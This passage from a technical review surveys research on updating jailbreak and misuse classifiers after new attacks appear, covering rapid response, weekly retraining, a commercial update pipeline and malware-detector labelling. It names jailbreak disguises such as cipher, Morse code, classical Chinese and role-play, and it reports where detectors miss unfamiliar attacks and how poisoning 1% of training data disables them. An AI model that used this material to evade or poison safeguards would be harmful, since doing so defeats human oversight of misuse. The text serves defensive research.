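An operator who notices a new attack method can collect examples of it and update the classifier, which then no longer has to rely on what the new attack shares with old ones. But the examples are often attacks that have already succeeded, so it matters how many examples operators need and how quickly they can update the classifier.

### How many examples it takes to choose a feature set

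Comparing old datasets can leave several sets of features that might be invariant. Kostin and colleagues calculated how many labelled examples from the new domain a developer needs to choose between them. The developer trains one predictor for each candidate set on plentiful old data and uses the new examples to compare the predictors. Suppose there are M candidates, the best one is nearly as good as any predictor could be, and its error is lower than every other candidate's by at least a margin Δ. The number of examples needed is then of the order of

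n = log(M) / Δ

Ten features have 1,024 subsets. Ignoring constants, choosing among them takes about 70 examples at a margin of 0.1 and about 700 at 0.01. The number of subsets matters much less than the margin. Doubling the number of subsets to 2,048 adds only about seven examples at a margin of 0.1.

The obvious method, picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples, has a much weaker guarantee. It may need on the order of log(M)/Δ² examples, or about 700 and 70,000 in the same two cases. Kostin and colleagues' procedure instead trains a predictor on half of the new examples and discards every candidate that clearly disagrees with it. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates and discard those that differ too much from the combination, and repeats this process. If the first step discards every candidate, the procedure uses the predictor trained only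 on new examples, which protects against misleading old data.

The guarantee also requires at least about d·log(d) examples, where d is the number of features. That is about 23 examples for ten features and 350 for the 80 features of a typical intrusion dataset. For two candidates, Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably succeed with far fewer than 1/Δ examples.

Their worked example shows why causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large. The label has two causes, which shift by an amount t, and two effects, one of which also shifts by t while the other stays stable. A predictor that uses the causes and the stable effect has an error of 0.5 whatever the shift. One that uses everything has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is lower for small shifts and higher once t exceeds about 1.2. The margin between them is 0.08 at t = 1.5 and 0.83 at t = 3, so recognising the better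 predictor takes about a tenth as many examples at the larger shift.

The theory covers linear regression, not the classifiers in most misuse detectors, and it assumes that the new domain stays fixed. An attacker who changes methods again after the update creates another domain. The theory also assumes a random sample of examples, but an operator may notice only the most obvious attacks.

### One example of each jailbreak strategy

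*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and concentrating on blocking each new kind quickly. Given one or a few successful jailbreaks, a language model writes imitations that use the same strategy to make other harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The defender then trains on these imitations along with benign prompts.

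Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by the classifier Llama Guard 2. They also tested variants of each strategy, such as requests in Morse code when the defender had seen requests in a Caesar cipher. Of five defences, fine-tuning Llama Guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well on the same strategies, but their effectiveness fell much more on the variants.

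Training on the imitations worked much better than training on the original examples alone. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the same strategies and the variants. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did.

They set the threshold so that the system refused the same share of benign training prompts as before. Refusals rose slightly on the benign test prompts. But both sets came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so refusals might rise more on other traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one set of benign prompts may give a different false positive rate on another.

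Every strategy in the test also had an example in the training data, so the results show only that a classifier can generalise from one example to close variants. They don't show that it can catch a strategy that no one has seen yet.

### Ten months of weekly updates

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied repeated updates to a jailbreak detector. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model as the detector, using the first month of data, then retrained it every week and tested it on the following week's prompts. One version received correct labels for all the new prompts. Another used self-training, in which the detector learns from its own labels for the new prompts.

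| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining the detector on its own labels reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, without any human labels after the first month. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could label the next week's prompts almost perfectly.

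The self-trained detector needs enough labelled data to start with, however. With only one week of it, the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never updated. Retraining less often made the self-trained detector even worse, but made little difference to detectors retrained with correct labels.

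The data are also skewed towards gradual change, because many later attacks reuse a template that the detector has already trained on. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues made these by sampling from 76 templates according to each template's popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website, then adding different harmful requests. The researchers also assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

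Self-training did badly on attacks that looked completely different from earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. The detector caught 10% of the attacks that produced a harmful answer with one method and 14% with the other. If a detector labels a new attack as benign, self-training then trains it on that wrong label.

### Updates to a classifier in use

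*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial prompt classifier since April 2026. The classifier belongs to Sangfor, a security company that employs some of the researchers. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them benign. The benign examples share the attack's form or subject, so the classifier can't identify attacks by form or subject alone.

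The system keeps the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and some easy ones. It trains a new classifier on these and the data from all earlier rounds. The new classifier goes into use only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat.

Ming and colleagues published results for six threats, which the classifier learned one after another. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were subjects its training had not covered. Their figures also show how much the earlier threats helped the classifier learn the next one.

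| Threat, in order | F1, original classifier | F1, just before its own update | F1, after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

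Training on earlier threats raised F1 on the next threat by 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat itself added another 11 to 74. To make updates unnecessary, an invariance method would have to gain those 11 to 74 points without training on the new threat. The training on earlier threats used no invariance penalty, so these results don't show how well such a method would have done.

The updates also reduced false positives. On role-play prompts, the original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests but flagged 66.9% of benign ones. In a test, the update cut the false positive rate to 1.7% with almost no change in detection. For gambling, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, while false positives fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

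Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

Detecting a new attack can be harder than learning to block it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when prompts look unfamiliar. In the paper's tests, the classifier needed a median of two updates to block every attack of a new type. But in Ming and colleagues' comparison, it never detected the two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text.

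### What updating costs

Updating a classifier cannot prevent the attacks that supply the first examples. Peng and colleagues therefore think it is not enough on its own when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. It is better suited to stopping misuse that needs many exchanges, or attackers who try a new method on minor requests first.

Better generalisation helps most where labels for a new attack arrive late, because the operator needs them to update the classifier. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with a new method and the old classifier catches 40% of them. If an update takes one day, 600 attempts succeed in that time. If labels take 60 days to arrive, as they can for fraud, 36,000 succeed. A classifier that generalised better and caught 60% would stop 200 more attempts in the first case and 12,000 more in the second.

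Labels also cost money. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, reduced the cost of labelling for Android and Windows malware detection by up to 90%, with detection comparable to that achieved by labelling everything. Experts label a few informative programs, and the developer retrains the detector. The retrained detector then labels the programs it is confident about, and the developer trains it again on the enlarged set. The experts label first because a detector that has not yet adapted would mislabel more programs, and later updates could reinforce those mistakes.

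Some wrong labels are deliberate. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers who corrupted 1% of a rapid response system's training data could make the updated classifier flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards for its models include rapid response, so such attacks could affect systems in use. Ming and colleagues require a human to confirm each threat, partly to make poisoning harder.

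Updating a classifier can also make it worse at detecting old attacks. Piet et al. and Ming et al. avoid this by keeping earlier data for retraining. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) points out that privacy rules may require an operator to delete that data.

### Using invariance and updates together

An operator can combine the two approaches by training a classifier for invariance and then updating it. If that classifier decays more slowly, it needs fewer updates, as TIF did on Android malware.

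Old datasets can also narrow the choice of features before new labels are used to make it. In Kostin and colleagues' example, if two old domains differ only in the first cause, eight feature sets pass the invariance test. The best set is among them, and a few labelled examples from the new domain can identify it. Invariant causal prediction instead keeps only the first cause, and its error grows without limit as the shift to the new domain grows. Narrowing the choice may reduce the number of labels needed only modestly. By the formula above, going from 1,024 candidates to 32 only halves it. The test can also reject every feature set, as it did on gene activity data, where Kostin and colleagues had to consider all 512 possible sets.

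Measuring invariance can also help an operator see why a detector is decaying. Minnei and colleagues compare each feature's association with malware or benign software in the training data with its association in the next period. A feature scores +1 if its association stays the same and −1 if it reverses, disappears or newly appears. A feature with no clear association in either period scores 0. The stability score is the average over all features. If six of ten features keep their association, one reverses, one loses its association and two have none in either period, the score is 0.4. Minnei and colleagues found that this score correlates with detection performance. Calculating it requires labels from the new period, so an operator without them can't use it as a warning.

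Piet and colleagues use a different kind of invariance to find attacks worth learning from. A reusable jailbreak can take any form, but it has to make the model answer harmful requests. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, their monitor replaces the request inside it with ten others and counts the kinds of harmful answer that result. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in their main data. On the two unfamiliar attack methods, it caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

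The monitor works only after the model has answered, and its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts review what it finds and add confirmed attacks to the detector's training data.
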